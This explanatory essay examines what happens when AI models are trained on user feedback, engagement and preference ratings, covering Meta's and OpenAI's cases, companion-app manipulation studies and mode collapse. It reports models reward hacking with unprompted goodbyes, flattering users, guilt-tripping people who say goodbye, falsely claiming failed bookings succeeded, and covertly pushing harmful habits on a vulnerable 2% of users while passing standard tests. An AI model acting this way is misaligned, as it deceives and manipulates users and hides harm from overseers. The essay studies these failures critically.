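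Han and colleagues trained three versions of the assistant, with the heart reward weighted at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. In all three, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
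| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A rise of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The size of the smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between reward scores have meaning. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the larger gap of 0.25 points means that annotators would choose the baseline's answer over the heart-trained model's roughly 56% of the time, so the heart-trained model was less helpful but still useful.

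The change in manner was easier to see. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the assistant started saying goodbye unprompted. In one example, it answers a user's greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times and gets a farewell each time. People often give a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one.

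The farewells can't explain most of the extra hearts, though. At the highest weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points. If each of these extra replies had twice the usual chance of a heart, they would add only about 2% to the total, and the total rose by 28%. Most of that rise presumably came from the warmer tone. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

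Han and colleagues saw visible reward hacking only at the higher weight. But both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the use of "bye" had nearly tripled at the lower weight. The lower-weight version seems to show a milder form of the same behaviour, and there is no sharp line between the two versions.

Chai's continuation label would have had the opposite effect. Suppose a user writes "ok", the chatbot answers "Bye, take care!", and the user taps the heart and leaves. That reply is a success in Meta's data but a failure in Chai's, because it is the last reply in its conversation. Training on Meta's record encourages a model to end chats, while training on Chai's encourages it to prolong them. It is therefore not very informative to say that a company trains its model "for engagement" without saying which behaviour it rewards.

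### Engagement as annotators judge it

Meta's later work on AI characters aimed to raise user engagement but relied mainly on paid annotators. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team started from Llama 3.1 and released eight of the versions after the public launch in July 2024.

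They judged success by two numbers:

breadth = the average, over all users in the test group, of the share of periods in which each user was active

depth = the group's total activity divided by the number of users who were active at all

If the periods are days, someone who chats on two days out of seven counts as 2/7 in the first average, and someone who never chats counts as zero. Nie and colleagues don't specify whether "activity" in the second formula means messages, minutes or something else. For both measures, the lift is the percentage by which the result for the group with the new model exceeds the result for the group with the old one.

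Depth can mislead because it leaves out inactive users. Suppose 20 people send 30 messages each, which gives a depth of 30. With a new model, those 20 people send just as many messages, and five more people send 10 each. Total messages rise from 600 to 650, but depth falls to 26. Breadth rises, so it helps to read the two together.

Neither measure scores individual replies, so neither can serve directly as a reward. Nie and colleagues instead had annotators rank pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and fitted Bradley–Terry reward models to the choices. They hoped this preference data would predict users' behaviour, and ran A/B tests to check whether it did. They chose preference data over user signals because the signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering. Using annotators also let them control the comparisons, for example by removing pairs that differed too much in length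 or number of emojis.

The reward models went out of date quickly. Nie and colleagues tested them on comparisons collected later and found accuracies between 50% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Training on the new comparisons raised this to between 61% and 74%. Fresh prompts also helped, as training on conversations with the latest model gave 10.6% more depth in an A/B test than training on conversations with older models.

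Seven of the eight released versions did better than the model they replaced, and the largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Pictures contributed to the gains as well as better writing. Letting characters draw pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%, and the next version, which let them add pictures unasked and made other changes, raised it by another 2.1%. Each test lasted seven days, which is too short to tell a lasting improvement from novelty. At Chai, the gains in retention kept growing for a month, but that was a different product with a much weaker model.

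The model got worse at mathematics and programming. Version 7, the last before the launch, scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. On MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, it scored 66.6% compared with 86.0%. Its score on easier school mathematics fell only from 95.1% to 92.3%. Nie and colleagues published these scores only for versions up to the seventh, so they don't show what happened after the launch. The scores also don't separate the effect of rewarding engagement from the effect of specialising a model in casual chat.

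Over the same period, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, as judged by a language model. Annotators had been marking such replies and rewriting some of them, which probably contributed more to this improvement than optimizing for engagement did.

### When the score rises and users don't follow

Version 12 was the one that failed in the live test, where breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Before releasing a model, Nie and colleagues had the reward model score its replies and the previous version's replies to the same prompts. A successful new version usually won between 50% and 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from real users, the highest figure up to that point.

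One warning had been that version 12 won only 43.7% of contests on prompts from internal testers, so it had improved on one set of conversations while getting worse on another. A second warning was a jump in emoji use in versions 11 and 12.

This is over-optimisation in a live product. Aouad and colleagues define it strictly, as the range in which raising the reward model's score lowers the real reward, and version 12 fits even that definition. Meta's heart-trained assistant doesn't, because its reward model predicted more hearts and users gave them. Its problem was reward hacking. It said goodbye often, which earned hearts without making it any better. An A/B test that measures engagement can detect a failure like version 12's, but one that counts hearts would not detect the problem with Meta's assistant.

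Gao and colleagues, who were the first to measure over-optimisation systematically, found that under best-of-N selection the real reward (in their case, the large reward model's score) follows a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model

Here α measures how fast the real reward rises at first, and β measures how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning the formula is R = d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues fitted the first curve to results for up to 1,000 samples and found that it still held for as many as 60,000. More preference data gave a higher peak and less over-optimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing.

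It isn't obvious why the real reward should fall. Suppose the reward model's score is a reply's true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Replies that score 2 points above average are then, on average, 1 point better than average. Selecting more strongly for high scores still improves quality on average, though only half as much as the scores suggest, so this kind of error can't explain the fall.

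Gao and colleagues conclude that there must be another cause when the real reward falls. One possibility is that the reward model's errors become larger and more one-sided on unusual, high-scoring replies, which it has rarely seen. Nie and colleagues explain version 12 in a similar way, saying that training had pushed it towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably.

After version 12, the team decided that a new version should win no more than 65% of contests against its predecessor, and ideally about 60%, and began treating very high win rates as suspicious. The next three versions stayed under the ceiling and did better with users, but the team had also changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce emojis. One failure and three improved versions are weak evidence for a ceiling of exactly 65%. The broader rule of distrusting a score that suddenly improves too much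 is easier to defend.

Nie and colleagues also decided against using signals from users as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. They had found four biases:

1. Users often ignore a clarifying question and then give a thumbs-up to the final answer. A reward model trained on thumbs therefore favours a long answer over a useful question.
2. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. This is the same pattern that produced Meta's farewells, and Nie and colleagues connect it with the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025.
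3. Some activities attract more positive reactions than others. A reward model can predict a reaction by recognising romantic role-play, say, without assessing the reply at all.
4. A user who was already pleased may react well to a mediocre reply. The reward model then learns to look at the mood of the earlier messages instead of the latest reply.

Nie and colleagues still used two user signals, continuing the chat and giving a thumbs-up, to help choose example replies for supervised fine-tuning. They also tried hearts but didn't keep them.

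Removing a bias from the reward model doesn't always remove it from the output. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the generator was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length in DPO-type training didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

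Using a reward model only to select replies is safer than training on it with reinforcement learning, partly because selection shifts the output less. Even choosing the best of 64 replies moves the distribution of outputs by only about 3.2 nats of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, but selection is also harder to push further in practice. Few companies could afford to generate a million replies for every message, while running the training for another day is easy.

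Zhu and colleagues compared selecting replies with training the chatbot on Ash, using the same combination of signals. Predicted retention kept rising as the number of replies to select from increased, up to 64. Reinforcement learning on the same reward more than doubled the length of the chatbot's turns, from 116 words to 253, without adding much content, and simulated users disengaged more often. A variant of DPO achieved high predicted retention, but when the researchers read the conversations, they found that the chatbot was repeating a filler token.

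## Whether approval and continued use serve the user

When Meta's team over-optimised its character model, users chatted slightly less, and an A/B test revealed the problem. A product can also fail when people give more thumbs-up, write more messages and come back more often, as the developer hoped, but are worse off for it. Collecting more engagement data won't reveal this failure, because engagement has gone up.

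### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering someone at the expense of accuracy or of that person's interests.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the April update to ChatGPT. The company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

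Adding a new reward can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose a frank reply to a bad business plan beats a flattering reply by 1 point on the primary signal but loses by 3 points on thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings. If the ratings have a weight of 0.25, the frank reply leads by 0.25 points overall, but at a weight of 0.5 the flattering reply leads by 0.5. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI gave no weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

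The checks before launch mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and their patterns of use. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to confirm this. The company relied on the users' reactions and later admitted that this was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

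OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. The later post promised tests for sycophancy and an optional trial phase for volunteers. OpenAI also committed to blocking a launch over personality or honesty problems even when the A/B tests look good. That commitment is the most relevant here because the A/B tests had looked good in April.

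### What the press has reported since

Later reporting makes the short-term explanation look incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

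The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises their findings. Daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's main measures of success. A version known internally as HH did best in the April A/B tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found it too flattering and warned against releasing it, but management went ahead.

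If that is right, OpenAI's first promise wouldn't have been enough. A thumbs-up is short-term feedback, but a return visit is about the longest-term signal an ordinary A/B test measures. HH won on return visits too, so "long-term satisfaction" would have to mean something other than coming back.

The Decoder also writes that OpenAI optimised the chatbot to boost interaction, but the episode it describes is a choice between finished versions, not training on return visits. A Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, describes the training more directly. People involved in the training told the newspaper that GPT-4o had learned from users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. OpenAI called this "local user preference optimization" internally. The choices are preference data, not an engagement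 signal. Early versions that relied heavily on them reportedly improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

Other reports concern commercial pressure on OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the newer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, and the company aimed for 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Newsday, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" in December and delayed other products to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a claim from unnamed sources that ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. These reports make it plausible that OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT more, but they don't establish what the company rewarded in training.

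OpenAI's own statements are narrower. *How your data is used to improve model performance*, which OpenAI updated in March 2026, states that the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out. Such training doesn't have to reward long conversations. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. Outside researchers have also found improvements. The non-profit laboratory Transluce, for example, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

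Enrique Cortés-Rello, an AI specialist quoted in Expansión's *¿La IA te dice lo que quieres oír?* (2026), sees no evidence that developers designed chatbots to hook people. He traces their agreeableness to the human writing they learned from, since people like to please one another. His explanation is compatible with OpenAI's, because a model can pick up the habit from its training text and thumbs-up ratings can then strengthen it.

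### Do people return to what benefits them?

The usual defence of engagement signals is that people come back to what benefits them. The idea is hard to dismiss, because nobody has to open a chatbot and people do abandon products that waste their time. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Writing another message, or coming back the next day, is a choice that the user makes.
2. Users make that choice because they expect to benefit.
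3. They are usually right about whether they benefit.
4. So a version of the product that people use more benefits them more.

Even if the first three statements are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. Someone who needs six messages to get a decent sonnet from a chatbot has a good reason to send each one, but would rather have got the sonnet after the first.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, doubt that continued use is always a considered choice. In their example, a party guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

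Kleinberg and colleagues model a person looking through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. An impulsive part of the person takes the next item whenever the last one was tempting enough. A reflective part decides whether to visit at all and, when the impulse is absent, whether to leave. They treat the reflective part's judgement as the person's real interest. The developer in the model wants to make people happy but can see only how long they stay.

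Four numbers determine the result. An item is worth v to the user while interest lasts, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the user is still interested, and a probability p that impulse carries the user on regardless. On average:

net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the extra ones added on impulse. If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away.

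Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The user then wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. Now suppose the developer makes the items more tempting without making them any better:

| Pull of impulse (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none, because the user stays away | 0 |

Visits get longer as benefit falls, until the user suddenly quits. The longest visits, of ten items, leave the user with no net benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the user's net benefit is always zero at the point of greatest engagement.

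Longer visits can benefit users, though. If p stays at 0 and the developer makes interest last longer, so that q rises to 0.9, the average visit is also ten items long, but the net benefit is 10. The developer can't tell this product from the one with no net benefit by visit length alone. Temptation and value can also rise together. If each item's value is 2 + p, raising p from 0 to 0.5 increases items per visit from 5 to 6 and net benefit from 5 to 6.5. Net benefit starts to fall only when p exceeds about 0.55.

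In this model, a return visit is better evidence than a long visit that the product serves the user, because the user's reflective part decides whether to come back. But a return visit is only evidence that the product is better than the alternative, perhaps only slightly. Chai's results fit this model reasonably well, since rewarding continued conversation lengthened chats the most and raised retention the least.

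The model is not based on data, and it describes feeds, where the next item appears automatically. In a chat, the user usually has to write something to continue, so impulse presumably has less influence. The model also assumes that the user's reflective part knows how much it benefits on average.

### Replies to a goodbye

Anything that keeps people talking after they have said goodbye works against their decision to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how apps that offer artificial friends and partners respond to a goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of them, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, a hint of something worth staying for, or a character grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app,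 a wellness service called Flourish, produced no such replies.

They then tested the effect on 1,161 people. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and said goodbye, and the companion gave one of six replies. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. Those who got a plain farewell stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those who read "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Clingy and coercive replies also kept people longer than the plain farewell did, but not as long as that message.

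They stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who got the teasing reply rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with 51 for those who got the plain one, but both groups expected the same enjoyment from continuing. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which someone had answered a manipulative reply. About three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, some apparently to spare the chatbot's feelings.

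An extra 82 seconds does little harm, but the result still undermines the premise that people continue because they expect to benefit, unless satisfying a moment's curiosity counts as a benefit. An A/B test that counts messages could also badly mislead a developer, because the teasing reply would win easily.

Measuring return visits would catch some of this. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The average rating was 74 out of 100 after the coercive reply, 46 after a neutral one and 43 after the teasing one. The difference between teasing and neutral was not significant, so the teasing reply, which had held people longest, did not measurably raise their stated likelihood of quitting. These ratings are stated intentions about a fictional app, so they may not predict what people would do with an app they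 use.

Why the real apps answer this way is less clear. De Freitas and colleagues read Flourish's clean record as a sign that a developer's aims matter. But among the other five apps, Chai had the lowest rate, 13.5%, even though it had used continued conversation as a reward in 2023. PolyBuzz's rate was 59%. Engagement training may produce clingy goodbyes, but so might a character's written instructions or a model's training on romantic fiction, and the audit can't separate these causes.

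### Flattering advice

Users can also be wrong about whether they have benefited. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) examined advice about quarrels. The researchers first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster in this sample to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. According to KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), a model told one poster who had left rubbish in a park with no bins that this was perfectly reasonable.

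In the main experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of them, chosen at random, got a chatbot that affirmed what they had done, about as often as commercial models do. The others got one that didn't. Afterwards, the people with the affirming chatbot were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a separate experiment, in which 804 people read about an invented conflict, the drop in this willingness was 28%.

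People nevertheless rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer comparing the two chatbots on user ratings or willingness to return would pick the flattering one. A user comparing their answers side by side would probably favour the flattering one too, so the problem isn't confined to engagement signals.

There are three reasons for caution. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after one conversation, not actual apologies. They compared two chatbots with each other, so the flattering one may have made people less willing to apologise, the other may have made them more willing, or both. And nobody heard the other party's side, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Still, the study assigned 800 people at random, so the difference between the groups is reliable. The friend who doesn't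 get an apology is also harmed, and that harm would not appear in users' behaviour even if they judged their own benefit perfectly.

Something similar could easily happen with creative work. Cheng told KIOS that chatbots also gush over people's writing when asked to edit it. A novelist who hears that her second chapter is superb will probably like the answer and return with the third, but may never fix the second. Cheng's experiments were about quarrels, so they don't measure how often this happens with manuscripts or how much it matters.

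### Harm that an average can hide

The comparisons so far have been between averages, but an average can improve while a few people do badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explored this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had a small Llama 3 model with ordinary safety training chat with users played by another language model, trained it on those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the cycle.

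When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few training cycles. In one setting, the chatbot was supposed to book travel, but the booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

The more worrying result came from a therapy-like setting in which only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent. The chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and kept giving the other 98% sensible advice. A developer who read a random sample of 100 conversations would expect to find about two bad ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

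The remedies only partly worked. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing in safety examples barely reduced the harmful advice in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data.

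No real person took part, so this shows what training can do, but not how often it happens. The model was also small and is now old. Whether the same thing would happen in a real product depends on whether some real users reward harmful replies as the simulated ones did. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough. That seems plausible, but a live product's signals are noisier than theirs, which could make it harder for training to find such a minority. A great many people noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but a model that flattered only 2% of its users would probably have stayed in use longer.

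### In defence of users' reactions

Paid annotators are not a safe substitute for users. They judge requests that aren't theirs, and Williams and colleagues think models can learn to game them too. Their main advantage is that a model usually has no information about the person judging its answer, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses. Users know things that annotators don't, such as whether a recipe worked. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong. Developers can also ask users again once the consequences are known.

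AI companies also have reasons to avoid flattery. Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) reports an argument by the *Financial Times*' data editor that AI companies face different incentives from social networks, because their customers often pay for accurate information, sometimes for important business decisions, and hold them responsible for errors. This is a good argument about a tool for accountants, but a much weaker one about companion apps, which mostly earn their money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and whose customers aren't looking for facts.

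Enjoyment and company are benefits in themselves. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that his earlier research had found that companion chatbots made people feel less lonely, and that an app could in principle offer this without the manipulation. A developer who treated every long conversation as a sign of harm would remove much of what people value in these products.

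The case against long sessions is weakest for fiction. Someone who spends three hours in an interactive detective story may be getting what they came for, which in the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues is a high q rather than a high p. The teasing goodbye is also less suspect in fiction, since serial novelists have long ended chapters by withholding something, and readers don't usually complain. Some of the clingy replies that De Freitas and colleagues counted came from role-play characters, and a jealous vampire who objects to the user's departure may be in character. It would be different if the user had stepped out of the story to say it was time for bed.

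People can still come to regret time spent on fiction. Researchers at the University of British Columbia analysed 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or feared they were. Role play and fantasy worlds were one of the three main patterns, according to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*. Some posters felt anxious when they tried to stop, or reported damage to their work, studies or relationships. The researchers looked only for people who were already worried, so the sample doesn't measure how common the problem is among everyone who enjoys these stories. Session length wouldn't identify these people either, because a contented reader and someone who keeps deleting and reinstalling the app may both spend three hours on it.

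## One good output and a good range of outputs

Training on people's ratings and habits can go wrong when people misjudge what is good for them. It can also go wrong when every judgement is sincere and sound, because raters judge single outputs, while a community receives the whole range that a model produces. Suppose twelve people each pick one month's photograph for a shared calendar, choosing between a sunset and a foggy street. All twelve might prefer the sunset and still dislike a calendar of twelve sunsets.

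### Choosing pictures and choosing worlds

The programmer and writer Linus Lee made this argument about image generators in a 2024 essay. He compares the problem to a wall of televisions in an electronics shop, all on their most vivid settings, because people who compare screens side by side tend to pick the brightest. His argument has three premises:

1. When people compare two pictures, they tend to pick the brighter, more colourful and more detailed one.
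2. They would not choose a world in which every picture looked like that.
3. Training on single comparisons produces that world.

If all three are true, training produces a range of pictures that people wouldn't have chosen, even though everyone answered carefully. Lee thinks developers should ask people which of two worlds they prefer, each with a model trained on a different dataset. Raters can't compare whole worlds, so developers ask about single pictures instead.

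For evidence, Lee compared DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI image generator, with Midjourney v6, which he considered the best available when he wrote. He made a few hundred pictures with the two systems, mostly from short prompts such as a subject followed by "watercolor on canvas". DALL-E 2 used colour and contrast in surprising ways, usually kept to one subject, and interpreted vague prompts inventively. Midjourney filled every part of the picture with detail, used flatter colour, and took prompts literally. He noticed the same traits in other recent generators, including DALL-E 3.

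Lee lists two possible explanations besides preference training, which he says DALL-E 2 never had. The systems learned from different pictures, and they generate pictures differently. Both gradually remove noise, but DALL-E 2 does this on the pixels themselves, while newer generators work on a compressed version, which might limit their range of colours. Lee says his comparison isn't scientifically rigorous, and it only partly fits his first premise. Midjourney's pictures were more detailed, but their colour was flatter, which is not what one would expect from raters who reward vividness.

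Following one generator through training avoids some of these problems. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a generator's pictures became less varied as training with standard DPO went on. The paper proposes a rival method, which creates an incentive to stress DPO's faults. But the change happened within one generator, so differences between two companies' systems can't explain it.

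### How good the premises are

Developers seem to take the first premise seriously. *VisionReward* (2024) breaks people's preferences for pictures into a checklist that includes whether the colours are bright and the details exquisite. According to *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), Arena randomly varied brightness, contrast and saturation when it trained a reward model on its five million votes, to make the scores less sensitive to such features.

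The evidence about faces is more direct. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people rank sets of four faces. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. In comparisons between real photographs, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge image quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

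Reward models showed the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues altered 100 face photographs one attribute at a time and scored the results. For four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score. Two scoring models not trained on human preferences didn't show this pattern. People can sincerely prefer attractive faces, but a generator trained on these scores will draw fewer plain ones.

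The second premise rests mostly on intuition. I find it hard to doubt in the calendar example, but Lee doesn't test it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises a related finding by Doshi and Hauser (2024) that help from generative AI raised the ratings of individual stories and made the stories more alike. This shows that higher ratings and less variety can occur together, but not that readers would accept lower-rated stories to get more variety.

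The third premise, which depends on the training objective, is better supported. The reward part of the objective is an average over single outputs, so it doesn't reward variety. If a sunset scores 2 and a foggy street scores 1, a model that always makes sunsets averages 2, while one that makes each half the time averages 1.5. The street scores 1 even if it follows eleven sunsets. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that when two outputs score the same, producing only one of them earns as much reward as mixing them. Only the KL penalty favors keeping some spread.

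The usual checks are also unlikely to reveal the loss. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that each output can still score highly after a collapse, so no measure applied to one output at a time will detect the collapse.

### The rainbow calculation

In Lee's example of how a base model behaves, if 2% of waterfall photographs contain a rainbow, 2% of the waterfalls the model generates should too. This is an idealisation, since a real model only approximates its training data.

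Suppose a reward model gives every waterfall with a rainbow 1 point more than every waterfall without one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people then choose the rainbow in 73% of comparisons, a clear but not overwhelming majority.

In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, the total Z(x) is the same for both kinds of picture, so it drops out when we compare them. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the result for any two outputs:

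log(π*(A)/π*(B)) = log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

For the waterfalls, it takes three steps to get the new share:

1. A share of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.
2. The reward gap is 1, so training multiplies those odds by exp(1/β). At β = 0.2 this is exp(5), or about 148.
3. The new odds are 148 to 49, or about 3 to 1, so 75% of the waterfalls have a rainbow.

The last column below shows how often people would choose the trained model's picture over the original model's, if they split evenly whenever both pictures have a rainbow or neither does.

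| β | Odds of a rainbow multiplied by | Waterfalls with a rainbow | Comparisons won against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 13% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 75% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.8% | 73% |

The raters' taste is the same in every row, but it barely changes the pictures at β = 1 and determines nearly all of them at β = 0.1. Half the waterfalls have rainbows at a β of about 0.26. A developer who judged the model only by comparisons would choose the last row, because its pictures win the most comparisons.

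*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. In these terms, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 is like counting the same evidence ten times.

Language models are usually trained with low values of β, between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They also prove more generally that such training over-represents majority tastes. Values of β are comparable only when rewards are on the same scale, though, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. In the rainbow example, the 73% figure sets the reward scale.

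As with the rhymed poems, better data wouldn't help here. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the imbalance persists even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. With no KL penalty, a 51% majority is enough to make the model give the favoured answer every time. In practice, training often stops well short of the exact solution, which weakens the effect, but Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early can't fully remove a bias in the target.

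Lee instead attributes the concentration to a loop in which preference training feeds a model's output back into it, pulling it towards a few reliably rewarded styles. Such a loop may well speed up the concentration, but the calculation doesn't require one. DPO has the same target and can train on a fixed set of pairs.

### Calibration, diversity and mode collapse

Lee objects mainly to a loss of calibration, by which he means that features no longer appear in the output as often as in the training data. Output diversity is how much the outputs differ from one another. Mode collapse is low diversity when many other outputs would have been acceptable. The rainbow example shows how these terms differ, though people often use them interchangeably.

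When the base model generates two pictures of waterfalls, the chance that exactly one has a rainbow is about 4%. At β = 0.2 the chance is 37%, so training has made the pictures more varied in this respect, but also badly calibrated. Variety collapses only at β = 0.1, where the chance falls to 0.4%. A developer who measured only diversity might welcome the model at β = 0.2 without noticing that rainbows had become 38 times as common.

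Suppose a tenth of the relevant pages wrongly give Sydney as the capital of Australia. A model calibrated to those pages will output Sydney a tenth of the time when asked for the capital. Post-training is meant to correct this, so that the model always outputs Canberra. The corrected model has lost that calibration and its answers have no diversity, but it hasn't suffered mode collapse, because only one answer is acceptable.

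Researchers also use "calibration" to mean the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites OpenAI's finding that RLHF made GPT-4's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy on questions. A model can safely give Canberra as Australia's capital every time, but it becomes misleading if it is just as confident in its wrong answers.

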